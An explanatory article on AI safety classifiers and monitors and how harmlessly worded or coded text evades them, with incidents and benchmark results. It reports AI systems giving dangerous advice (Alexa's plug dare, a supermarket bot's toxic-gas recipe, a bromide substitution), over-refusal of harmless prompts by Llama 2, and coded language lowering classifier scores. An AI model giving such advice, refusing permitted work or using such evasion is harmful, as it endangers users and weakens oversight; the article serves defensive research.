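# Detecting hazardous AI outputs that are worded harmlessly

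## How safety classifiers judge text, and how harmless wording can hide a hazard

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, usually use automatic safety classifiers to help stop dangerous text. A safety classifier is a model that labels text as hazardous or acceptable, so that the company can block hazardous text or send it for review. Much hazardous text is easy to label because it is full of alarming words, but some is worded harmlessly. For example, advice to throw water on burning cooking oil uses only ordinary kitchen words, but following it could cause serious injury.

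### Where the checks sit

A monitor is any automatic check on a model's traffic, and monitors differ in what they read. An input classifier reads only the user's request, an output classifier reads only the model's answer, and an exchange classifier reads both together. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations instead of text and turns them into a score. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes each word.

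Many of the classifiers that read text are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to classify text for safety. An early one, which Meta presented in *Llama Guard* (2023), treated labelling requests and labelling answers as separate tasks, but the request could still affect the label for the answer. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that when Llama Guard was given a blank answer, and so had only the request to go on, its probability for "safe" was 62.1% if the request was harmless and 29.0% if it was harmful.

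*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described a system at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that used one classifier to check the model's input and another to check its output. At every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier produced a new score estimating, from the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful, so the system could stop an answer partway through. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, which means making authorised attempts to get it to fail in order to find its weaknesses.

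A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced that pair with an exchange classifier and tested that change separately before moving to a cascade. In their final cascade, a probe that needs little compute scores all traffic, and only exchanges above a first threshold go to a larger classifier that needs more. About 5.5% of real traffic reached the larger classifier. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, because otherwise one odd word with a high score could get a whole answer flagged.

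Probes need little extra compute because the model has already done most of the computation. They used to be less accurate than classifiers built on a language model, but we can no longer assume they are. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe trained on more than a million labelled passages from AI agents' sessions. In a test, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages, while a text monitor built on the language model Kimi K3 caught 72.7%.

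Large developers now use several of these checks at once. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) mentions probes in live deployments of Google's Gemini models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists the model's own refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection, with activation classifiers as a more recent addition. A hazardous text then has to get past every check, but the additional checks help only to the extent that they miss different texts.

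### From a score to a decision

A typical monitor gives text a numerical score and flags it if the score is above a threshold that someone has chosen. A flag may lead to the answer being blocked or sent to a human reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a milder outcome for the company's model Claude Fable 5, in which a flagged request goes to a less capable model.

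Two rates describe how well the monitor works: recall, the share of hazardous items it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the corresponding false positive rate.

Researchers therefore usually fix the false positive rate first. They run the monitor over harmless text, find the score that only a chosen share of the text exceeds, and measure recall at that score. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues also used WildChat, but allowed only 0.1% for most of their comparisons. Alfano and colleagues allowed 5%, on harmless sessions they had chosen to be difficult. Their 93.1% recall therefore can't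 be compared with recall figures from the other two papers.

A threshold also discards information. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), a study of the social network's automatic moderation, found harmful posts that scored just below fixed cut-offs. The system treated them the same as posts that scored 0.10. It also took no action on posts with near-maximum scores in categories that had no rule.

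The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) adds a middle label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The report scores the guard with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. On a set of test prompts called Aegis, the largest version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, ToxicChat, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode. The better mode changed because the two sets use different standards for what counts as unsafe.

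A classifier can miss harmful text for reasons unrelated to wording. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, the guard model ShieldGemma missed 50.2% of the harmful items, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm.

### Judging by words and judging by meaning

Lexical moderation judges a text by its words and surface patterns. Its oldest form is a list of banned words or a set of regular expressions (search patterns that also match variants of a word). *Aetheria* (2025), which reviews these methods before proposing a newer one, says they are fast and simple and catch blatant violations. It also finds that they are poor at telling a threat from talk about a video game, and often miss harm that a text only insinuates. Semantic moderation judges a text by what it means or does, regardless of its wording.

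Guard models may not do semantic moderation, even though they are language models. A model can learn during training that certain words nearly always come with the label "unsafe", and then behave much like a list of banned words. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, called this lexical overfitting. They wrote 250 harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process, that is, stop a running program. Llama 2, a chat model, fully refused 38% of them under its original instructions and partly refused another 21.6%. These results are for old models, and they measure refusals by a chat model rather than flags from a monitor. Karne reports that current guard models, used as released, flag between 0 and 4% of the same questions.

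Dependence on words also causes classifiers to miss hateful text that contains no openly abusive language. *Safety-Flag* includes a sentence that calls for keeping disabled children out of public schools. It contains no slur, and one of the three language models shown judging it did not flag it. On the same benchmark, a harmless remark that someone had made about themselves was flagged. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) measured such misses on a larger scale in an audit of AutoMod, the chat filter of the streaming site Twitch. AutoMod's recall was 6% and 7% on two collections of hateful messages that mostly avoid open abuse.

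Developers try to train this shortcut away. One method uses hard negatives, harmless training examples that closely resemble harmful ones. For instance, Qwen3Guard's developers paired a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake, so that the classifier would not treat the word "make" alone as a sign of harm.

### Wording risk and outcome risk

Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, offer the clearest way to distinguish the two errors. They separate how alarming a request sounds from how much harm would follow if someone fulfilled it. They call the first quantity "semantic risk", but "wording risk" is a better name because it concerns the surface of the text, and semantic moderation is supposed to look beneath the surface. The second quantity is outcome risk. Each can be high or low, and they built a benchmark on the four resulting combinations.

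| | High outcome risk | Low outcome risk |
|---|---|---|
| **High wording risk** | Wording and outcome agree: an open request for help with an assault | False alarm likely: how to "kill" a computer process |
| **Low wording risk** | Miss likely: advice to put water on burning oil | Wording and outcome agree: how to bake a cake |

A monitor that looked only at words would get both of the "agree" cells right. If a test's harmful examples all sound harmful and its harmless ones all sound harmless, a list of banned words will score about as well as a monitor that carefully assesses consequences. Test designers need examples from the two mismatched cells to distinguish the two methods.

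Wu and colleagues were writing about chat models, where the mismatches appear as harmful answers and needless refusals. They argue that both come from weak reasoning about what an action leads to, but the table doesn't establish that. For a monitor, the corresponding errors are misses and false alarms. A monitor might miss the burning oil because it relies on vocabulary or because it lacks the fact about how water affects burning oil, and these faults would need different fixes.

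### Three ways harmless wording hides a hazard

"Low wording risk, high outcome risk" covers several situations that differ in what a reader would need in order to see the danger.

Recognizing a hazard sometimes requires outside knowledge. Mei, Kabir and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems*, distinguish overtly unsafe text, such as advice to punch somebody, from covertly unsafe text, such as the advice to put water on a grease fire. Nobody has disguised the hazard in that advice, and the writer may sincerely believe it. Mei and colleagues are concerned only with physical harm, and they trace covertly unsafe text to a missing fact, two pieces of advice that are safe separately but dangerous together, or a falsehood. In some of their cases, the danger depends on who is reading. Almond milk is a fine substitute for cow's milk unless the person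 asking has a nut allergy, so a monitor would need to know about that person as well as have general knowledge. They also point out that keywords or known patterns can't automate a search for such text, which makes examples hard to collect for training and hard to catch in use.

In other cases a harmless name stands for a dangerous thing. As an innocent example, suppose four friends planning a surprise party agree to call it "the dentist appointment". One of them asks a chatbot to write a reminder that the dentist appointment has moved to seven on Saturday and that everybody should park round the corner. An output classifier receives a short message about a dentist. Knowledge of dentistry would not help it, because the missing fact is the friends' private agreement. A monitor that reads the request with the answer can connect the name to the party if the friends made the agreement earlier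 in the same conversation, but not if they made it over lunch, because the traffic then contains no trace of it.

A writer can also use words in their normal sense and leave the aim unstated. Karne uses "explicitness" to mean how plainly a text states its aim, whatever that aim is. Someone who wants to avoid a dinner on Friday can ask for help getting out of it, or ask what people generally say when they can't make it to a dinner. The same reply would answer both questions, but only the first states the aim. People are often indirect out of politeness, so indirectness alone is not evidence of bad intent. OpenAI treats a related situation as a separate category in its testing. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* refers to severe cases in which the risk comes from the broader context and not from an explicit request.

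These situations can overlap, and they don't affect requests and answers equally. An unstated aim is mainly a feature of requests. The answer to a vague question may be concrete, so an output classifier may catch something the input classifier let through. Missing outside knowledge is mainly a problem with answers, since an innocent request can lead to a dangerous answer. Results from tests on requests therefore don't necessarily apply to outputs.

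Ciphers, deliberate misspellings and tasks that a user splits into innocent-looking parts are different problems, because the hard part is recovering or reassembling the text before anyone can judge it.

### What the rates mean when hazards are rare

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges and 100 of them are hazardous. A false positive rate of 1% on the 999,900 harmless exchanges produces about 10,000 false alarms, and a rate of 0.05% produces about 500.

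Both rates are realistic. Karne used 1%, and the final system built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of all queries during a month-long trial on live traffic. The 0.05% includes correct flags, so the false positive rate could be slightly lower. For recall, we can use 90% and 15%. Both are within the range that Karne measured for guard models on harmful requests, where recall depended on the guard and the wording.

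| Recall | False positive rate | Hazards caught | Hazards missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 10 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 10 | about 500 | 15% |
| 15% | 1% | 15 | 85 | about 10,000 | 0.15% |
| 15% | 0.05% | 15 | 85 | about 500 | 2.9% |

Even the best row is wrong more than five times out of six. The last column follows from a formula that Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, apply to monitors of AI agents. If π is the share of traffic that is hazardous, then

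$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

When π is 0.0001, there is so much harmless traffic that false alarms far outnumber correct detections. If only 10 of the million exchanges were hazardous, precision in the best row would fall from 15% to under 2%.

Abbasi and colleagues found the same effect with real detectors. One of them did fairly well on a standard measure, scoring a random hijacked session higher than a random normal one about 88% of the time. At a 2% attack rate, it still raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. They also audited eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples in the mixed test sets. Proportions that high make a weak monitor look better than it is. On a test set that is half hazardous,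 about 94% of the flags from the monitor with 15% recall and a 1% false positive rate will be correct, although it still misses 85 hazards in every 100.

Harmless wording lowers a classifier's recall because disguised hazards get low scores. An operator can lower the threshold to catch them, but this causes more false alarms across all the harmless traffic. In this example, going from a 1% to a 5% false positive rate would add about 40,000 false alarms. Some developers deliberately accept some of this increase. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic says that it chose a wider safety margin because of the model's stronger hacking abilities, and that its classifiers will continue to block some harmless or borderline uses.

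Misses are also harder for an operator to notice than false alarms. Users complain about false alarms, and reviewers can count them, but a missed hazard looks like any other exchange. A monitor with 90% recall and 100 hazards in its traffic will raise 90 correct flags, and so will a monitor with 15% recall and 600 hazards. The operator can't tell from the flags whether 10 hazards got through or 510. To find out, someone has to run the monitor on texts already known to be hazardous, including some that are worded harmlessly.

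## Dangerous advice in everyday words: incidents and early tests

Some of the clearest examples of dangerous text in harmless words come from consumer products, where nobody had disguised the danger. Three became public between 2021 and 2025: a voice assistant's dare, a supermarket's recipe and a chatbot's answer about salt.

### Three incidents

In December 2021 a ten-year-old girl asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, for a challenge. Alexa answered with a one-sentence dare involving a coin and an electrical plug. The sentence named only everyday objects, but Romper's *Mom Says Amazon Alexa Suggested Her Daughter Touch A Penny* pointed out that following it could have caused an electric shock or a fire. The girl's mother was with her and nobody tried it, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Alexa had apparently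 drawn on an online article that warned readers about such dares. The instruction became dangerous when Alexa repeated it without the warning. Amazon said that it had fixed the error and was taking steps to prevent similar ones.

In 2023 the New Zealand supermarket chain Pak'nSave launched the Savey Meal-bot, which turned a list of leftovers into a recipe. Liam Hehir, a political commentator, wondered whether it had any safety checks and entered water and two cleaning products. He got a recipe for an "aromatic water mix" that would have released toxic gas. It advised him to "serve chilled and enjoy the refreshing fragrance", according to Newshub's *Pak'nSave's AI meal bot suggests recipes for toxic gas and poisonous meals* (2023). Other users entered other things that are unsafe to eat and got recipes that were just as cheerful.

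Although the recipe sounded like a cookbook, even a list of banned words could have caught it, because both cleaning products appeared by name in the request and the answer. Pak'nSave's parent company, Foodstuffs, told Newshub that the bot already had rules against items that aren't ingredients, and that the company would keep fine-tuning the controls. TRT World's *New Zealand supermarket AI meal planner app suggests poisonous recipes* describes a later test in which the bot rejected a list containing a household product. According to Museum of Failure's *AI Meal Planner*, programmers had replaced free text entry with a fixed list of supermarket items. This is still lexical moderation, but with a list of permitted words instead of banned ones. It suits a recipe bot because only food belongs in a recipe, but a general chatbot can't restrict its users' vocabulary like that.

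TRT World identifies the model behind the bot as OpenAI's GPT-3.5. When a user gave the same items to ChatGPT, OpenAI's own chatbot, it advised against combining them, according to The Grocer's *How's this recipe for a refreshing drink?*. ChatGPT may have been running a different model that day, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the bot failed because its task was to make a recipe from anything it received, not because it lacked the necessary chemical knowledge.

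The third case caused serious harm. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who read about the harms of table salt, consulted ChatGPT, and then spent three months using a chemical he bought online in place of salt. He came to an emergency department worried that his neighbour was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate. His doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning. He spent three weeks in hospital, partly under an involuntary psychiatric hold, and recovered.

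The doctors had no access to the conversation, so the exact wording of ChatGPT's answer is unknown. The man remembered reading that one substance could replace the other, and the doctors thought this probably referred to a different use, such as cleaning. If they were right, the answer may have been true and became dangerous only when he applied it to food. When the doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 a similar question, it mentioned the same kind of chemical and said that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know.

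Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who pointed to the terms of use, which tell users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice. The spokesperson also said that OpenAI's safety teams work to train its products to send people to professionals, but did not mention a specific fix.

*OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026) covers a more recent complaint, in which a Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care.

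### What incidents leave out

Products in public use have given people dangerous advice in plain or friendly language, and any checks they had did not stop it.

The three cases don't show how often dangerous advice in everyday words occurs. Only the Meal-bot case has anything like a total to divide by, since Foodstuffs said the bot had generated 35,000 meal ideas, but there is no count of the dangerous ones. The best-known of those came from people who had deliberately entered inedible things, so even an exact count would be a poor guide to the risk for a shopper entering leftover chicken.

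Some failures also get more publicity than others. People share a cheerful recipe for toxic gas because it is funny, but a poisoning is much harder to trace to a chatbot. The bromide patient at first told the hospital he took no medications or supplements, and explained his diet experiment only after his mental state improved. If he had never mentioned ChatGPT, nobody would have counted the case as an AI incident.

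People can also drop caveats when they retell a story. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*, which revisited the bromide case in 2026, states as fact that the chatbot suggested the swap. The doctors were more careful in their report because they never saw the chatbot's answer.

Finally, none of the accounts includes a safety classifier's score for these texts. A classifier may have checked the text and passed it, or the product may have had no classifier. Researchers who want to test monitors on such texts first need to define what to collect.

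### Counting the steps to the harm

Mei and colleagues supplied such a definition in 2022, when they distinguished overtly from covertly unsafe text. The distinction is part of a longer scale that sorts text by how much a reader has to infer to see the physical harm, in steps they call "degrees of separation".

The category depends first on whether following the text would cause physical harm and, if so, on whether the text is openly violent. Openly violent advice is overtly unsafe, with zero degrees of separation. The advice about burning oil is covertly unsafe, with one degree, because the reader has to add a fact. Text that would lead to harm only through a longer chain of events is indirectly unsafe, with two or more degrees. The paper's example is the remark that somebody "has no life", which gives no instruction but could contribute to self-harm in a person already at risk.

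In this test, Mei and colleagues take text literally. They classify advice to eat potatoes to cure cancer as safe, because eating potatoes is safe. The advice becomes unsafe if it adds that no other treatment is necessary, because a person who follows it will leave the cancer untreated. They classify dangerous advice as unsafe even if the writer meant it as a joke. They put text that is dangerous on only one of two possible readings in the indirect category.

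Alexa's dare is a clear example of covertly unsafe text. The answer about salt fits the definition less well. If ChatGPT wrote only that one chemical can replace another, and never told anyone to eat it, then the text taken literally recommends nothing dangerous, and the man made the decision to eat the chemical himself. A monitor that followed the definition exactly could let the answer through, even though it came before the worst outcome of the three. Degrees of separation measure how hard a harm is to see, not how severe it is.

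The degrees may also affect who is liable. Courts often ask whether a producer could have foreseen a harm, and Mei and colleagues expect harms to become less foreseeable as the degrees increase. They still argue that developers should give covertly unsafe text the same priority as overtly unsafe text.

One of their suggestions applies directly to the Alexa case. An assistant that answers from web searches could check whether the source page is satirical or tends towards dangerous content, which is context the answer alone doesn't contain. Their main concern, though, was stopping models from producing such text. They chose not to focus on detection because of possible censorship, but noted that a dataset of unsafe advice could also be used to build a safety classifier.

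### SafeText

An overlapping group of researchers published such a dataset in the same year. Levy, Allaway and colleagues (2022), in *SAFETEXT*, needed dangerous advice that no keyword search could find, so they went to two forums on the website Reddit where people post bad advice as a joke. They collected about 17,000 posts and narrowed them down in stages:

1. Five paid workers judged each post, and it stayed in if at least four agreed that it could lead to physical harm. This left 2,147 posts.
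2. Five workers then said whether a child would have the common sense not to follow the advice. A post stayed in if at least three said no, which removed most of the openly violent jokes and left 370.
3. The researchers split each post into a situation and a piece of advice. Some situations were the same, so there were 367 of them.
4. Other workers wrote safe advice for each situation.

The result was 370 unsafe and 1,095 safe pieces of advice. Because every situation has both kinds, a model can't get the right answer from the topic alone, but it may be able to use other clues. The unsafe advice averages seven words against five for the safe advice, and it came from Reddit users who were joking, while the safe advice came from paid workers. A classifier trained on this data might learn to recognize the style of a joke rather than unsafe advice.

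Levy and colleagues did not train a detector for their test. They showed each situation and piece of advice to GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models, and asked whether the text might cause or indicate harm, yes or no. GPT-3 correctly identified 75.9% of the unsafe advice (its recall) and 88.8% of the safe advice, which is a false positive rate of 11.2%. The unsafe tips it labeled safe included a cure for squeaking brakes that could have left a car less able to stop.

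Levy and colleagues called the model "surprisingly good" at this, and for 2022 it was, but it would have been useless as a monitor. On a service with 100 hazards in a million exchanges, at those rates it would have caught 76 hazards and raised about 112,000 false alarms. They also tried only one wording of the question, and GPT-3 was known to be sensitive to wording, so a different prompt might have given a better result.

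Two other methods did worse. One used models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Ideally, unsafe advice would contradict its situation, since it is the wrong thing to do there. The three models labelled only 10.0%, 17.8% and 32.4% of the unsafe cases as contradictions, and nearly all the rest as "neither". The other method measured how predictable each piece of advice was to GPT-2, an older language model. The safe advice was more predictable in just 44% of the situations, so a monitor could not find dangerous advice by looking for improbable text. Levy and colleagues suspect that text like the Reddit jokes was in the model's training data.

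They also let models complete the situations freely and had workers check the results. About 0.5% of GPT-3's completions were unsafe, compared with 1.5% of GPT-2's and 7% of those from a version of GPT-2 trained further on a database of common-sense knowledge. The further-trained model's rate was probably higher because it nearly always proposed an action, while the other two often wrote something that wasn't advice, and text that recommends nothing can't be covertly unsafe. Modern assistants give advice constantly, so the low rates for GPT-2 and GPT-3 don't apply to them.

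The SafeText dataset is small, does not distinguish minor injuries from deaths, and used only workers living in four English-speaking countries. The models tested are also several generations old. SafeText is now mainly useful as a record of how the problem looked when researchers first measured it.

### Hazards that appear only in the picture

*OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that puts part of the hazard in an image. It has 455 pairs of a picture and a question, for models that read both. To invent an example, somebody might send a photo of a bookcase leaning away from the wall and ask for ideas for decorating its top shelf. The question is innocent, but the model has to notice the lean and consider what would happen next.

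Wen and colleagues used AI models to write the scenarios. They generated some of the pictures and took others from real sources. They discarded cases that were dangerous only if the user had bad intentions. When a question named the hazard visible in the picture, they made the question vaguer. Finally, people helped select cases where leading models had failed.

They tested 13 models under three conditions: with the original question, with a written safety policy for the relevant category of hazard, and with the question rewritten to state a malicious aim. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B scored the answers. For each of six models, the table gives the percentage of cases in which the model recognized no hazard at all.

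| Model | Original question | With a safety policy | With an openly malicious aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29.7 | 9.2 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.5 | 7.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 51.0 | 17.6 | 4.8 |
| o4-mini | 52.5 | 31.9 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 53.6 | 2.9 | 3.7 |
| Doubao 1.6 | 61.5 | 24.0 | 6.8 |

Gemini 3 Pro did best on the original questions. The paper's abstract gives 67.5% as the highest failure rate among closed models, but the detailed results list that rate for a small open model. The highest rate for a closed model is Doubao's 61.5%.

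The policy removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's failures and more than three quarters of GPT-5.1's, although it gave them no new information about the picture. Wen and colleagues conclude that the models' failures don't come only from a lack of reasoning ability. This seems right, because the models could recognize most of the hazards but often didn't check for them. ChatGPT's warning about the supermarket recipe also supports this conclusion. Extra thinking may not help unless it is directed at the hazard. A variant listed as Gemini 3 Pro Think did worse than the standard version, missing the hazard completely in 40.9% of cases. Wen and colleagues also trained two smaller models to consider consequences without being given a policy, which reduced their failures to 7.3% and 5.7%.

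The policy's benefit in real use could be smaller. Each policy was written for the category of the case, so it gave the model a hint about the kind of danger to look for, but an operator doesn't know in advance which category a request belongs to. All 455 cases also contain a hazard, so the results include no false positive rate, and a policy that made a model flag harmless cases too would score just as well.

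The researchers deliberately kept cases that leading models got wrong, so 29.7% is not the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro overlooks hazards in everyday use. Another weakness is that GPT-5 helped to write the scenarios and grade the answers, and Qwen3-VL-32B graded its own answers. The models were also answering users, not monitoring somebody else's answers, and a monitor explicitly told to look for harm might do better.

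*HelpBench* (2026) more recently tested text-only advice on privacy, safety and security. Across all models, 14% of answers scored below 65% on its marking scheme. Not all of those answers were dangerous, since models could also lose marks for solutions that were too expensive or too much work. But when asked about removing spyware, most models explained the technical steps without mentioning that suddenly removing it could provoke physical violence. Such an answer can be technically correct at every step and still be dangerous because of how another person may react.

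## Coded language on social platforms

People on social media often choose harmless words on purpose, because they expect an automatic system to remove or bury a post that uses the plain ones. Nobody was trying to disguise the danger in Alexa's dare or the advice about burning oil. Researchers were studying this coded language before guard models existed, and they had millions of real posts to work with.

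### Who writes in code, and why

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, define "algospeak" as deliberately shortening, misspelling or replacing words in social media posts. Suppose a dieting forum automatically deletes any post containing the word "cake". Members start calling it "brick", and one writes that they had two slices of brick at a birthday party. The filter lets the post through, and every regular understands it. The moderators could ban "brick" too, but then they would also delete posts about actual bricks, and members would pick another word.

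Some people use coded language to break platform rules, including extremists who spread hate and communities that encourage eating disorders. Although they have broken no rule, people who post about sex education, mental health or gay and lesbian life often change their words too, because they expect a filter to flag the plain word regardless of context. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropology professor who calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship", told the Illinois News Bureau that TikTok's moderation disproportionately affects users who are already marginalized. She and a co-author reported that TikTok sometimes deletes or suppresses posts that refer to subjects such as suicide, race, gender and sex.

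Many people use coded words only because they fear that platforms will flag their harmless posts by mistake. A coded word is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and a platform that treated it as proof would punish these people.

### Guessing a word from its surroundings

*Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) divides the problem into finding the words that people use as code and working out what each one stands for.

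To find coded words, their system starts with the plain words that moderators care about, which on the dieting forum would just be "cake". It collects every sentence containing one of them, blanks the word out, and has BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, suggest replacements. "I had two slices of ___ at the party" says a lot about the missing word, while almost anything fits "Where can I get ___?" The system keeps a sentence only if one of the plain words is among BERT's five best guesses. It then gives every word $c$ in BERT's vocabulary a total score,

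$$w_c = \sum_m h_{c,m}$$

where $h_{c,m}$ is the probability that BERT assigns to $c$ in the blank of sentence $m$. Zhu and colleagues first trained BERT further on the forum's own posts, so it would have learned that "brick" turns up in the same places as "cake", and "brick" would get a high total.

Zhu and colleagues tested their method for finding slang on collections of posts about drugs, weapons and sex. Among the ten highest-scoring words, 50%, 40% and 70% respectively were on reference lists of known slang. Among the top hundred, the shares were 36%, 20% and 19%. Filtering out uninformative sentences helped, as the top-ten figures without the filter were 30%, 30% and 50%. The reference lists were also incomplete. When Zhu and colleagues examined ten drug-related words that had been counted as mistakes, they concluded that only five were.

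The system could often detect that a word was suspicious, but usually could not identify what it meant. To identify the meaning of "brick", it collects the sentences that contain the word and blanks it out. One classifier discards the sentences that seem to be about literal bricks, a second predicts which plain word belongs in each remaining gap, and the system picks the most common prediction. That prediction was correct for 20% of the drug terms, 33% of the weapon terms and 32% of the sexual terms, compared with 3%, 11% and 8% for random guessing.

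Zhu and colleagues also measured how coded words affected an existing classifier. They took sentences containing plain terms, substituted slang, and scored both versions with Perspective API, Google's tool for rating how toxic a comment sounds. The average score fell from 0.612 to 0.522 for sentences about sex and from 0.209 to 0.178 for those about drugs, and barely changed for those about weapons. These drops are small, but the sentences about drugs and weapons scored low even in plain language, which left little room for a decrease.

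In early experiments on hate speech, the method produced many false matches, probably because people use slurs interchangeably, while a drug name usually means one drug. Zhu and colleagues also didn't know whether anyone in their data was trying to evade moderation, since slang may simply be a group's normal name for something. They expected the method to hold up fairly well against deliberate evasion, because an evader would also have to disguise the surrounding words, which might confuse the intended readers. They had no data to test this.

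### What newer models can infer

*Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) continued this work with a small specialized model that also uses information beyond text. The model did better than GPT-3.5 and Qwen-VL, but these general models were already old.

In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to track the opioid crisis across whole populations, and they oppose using the method to censor or profile individuals.

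One test used 5,895 Twitter posts containing a common word that is also slang for an opioid. Only 28 of the posts were about opioids. GPT-5 found 25 of them and raised 5 false alarms, while Gemini found 27 and raised 45. Gemini's false positive rate was below 1%, yet most of its flags were wrong. Some of these errors are debatable, since the human annotator had marked all 5 of GPT-5's false alarms and 25 of Gemini's as "unsure".

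A second test did not start from a keyword. The four models found between 69% and 97% of the opioid posts, and six published word lists found between 5% and 39%. When they flagged a post, most of the lists were right more often than the models. The percentages of posts found are probably too high, because the annotator checked every post that GPT-4 had flagged or was unsure about, but only a small sample of the roughly 265,000 others. Opioid posts that the models missed were therefore less likely to be counted.

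The third test is the most relevant to new codes. Carpenter and colleagues took 160 posts, half of them about opioids, and replaced the ambiguous word in each with the name of a Pokémon, a meaning no model could have learned in training. The models had been right on at least 90% of the original posts. After the replacement, about 98% of their flags were still correct, but on average they flagged only 59% of the opioid posts. Context was enough to identify many of the posts, but the models had also been relying on knowing the slang.

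Missing four posts in ten matters less when studying a whole platform. Carpenter and colleagues point out that a few detected posts may be enough for a researcher to notice a new term and search for it elsewhere.

The choice of model also affects which errors a platform gets. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese online reviews, such as the complaint about food in its title. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but raised more false alarms, Qwen2.5-7B's flags were most often correct, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance of recall and precision.

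### The same words from a stranger and a sibling

In all these tests, a reader who understood the coded word could usually judge the post. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a case in which understanding every word isn't enough. A 13-year-old receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". It may be part of an attempt to isolate the child for abuse if an unknown adult sent it, but it is harmless if an older sibling sent it while planning a surprise present. The text is the same in both cases, so even a perfect reader of English who saw nothing else would have to give both messages the same score.

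Sabadin and colleagues invented this pair to illustrate a wider argument that harm lies in what a message does, such as asking for secrecy, demanding money or cutting someone off from friends. People do these things in every language, although the words differ. In their view, a system that judges by vocabulary will often raise false alarms about the same communities it fails to protect.

The study tested the claim in the second half of its title, that existing moderation is lexical, meaning that it relies on particular words. Native speakers had written or checked the test sentences, which came from public hate speech collections in eleven languages. Each language had about 140 hateful sentences with no slurs, swearing or explicit insults, and about 900 harmless sentences that look hateful, for example because they quote a hateful remark to condemn it. In most languages, the three guard models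 classified only a sample of the harmless sentences.

The main measure was the probability that a system scores a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The keyword list produces no scores, so for it and for individual native speakers, Sabadin and colleagues averaged the share of hateful sentences judged correctly with the share of harmless ones judged correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the eleven languages.

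| System | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences missed | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0–53% | 54–100% | 0.43–0.53 |
| Toxicity classifier | 39–62% | 19–54% | 0.52–0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 23–50% | 15–72% | 0.54–0.73 |
| Qwen3Guard, larger | 20–31% | 9–77% | 0.54–0.84 |
| PolyGuard | 57–69% | 1–40% | 0.54–0.87 |
| Individual native speakers | | | 0.70–0.99 |

Across five systems and eleven languages, 51 of the 55 combinations performed reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the standard was low because the native speakers had called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful. The fourth, PolyGuard in Dutch, was borderline.

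In nine of the languages, average separation rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for the larger one, but in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 for all three guard models. Native speakers scored 0.86 and 0.92 on the same sentences, so the sentences were readable.

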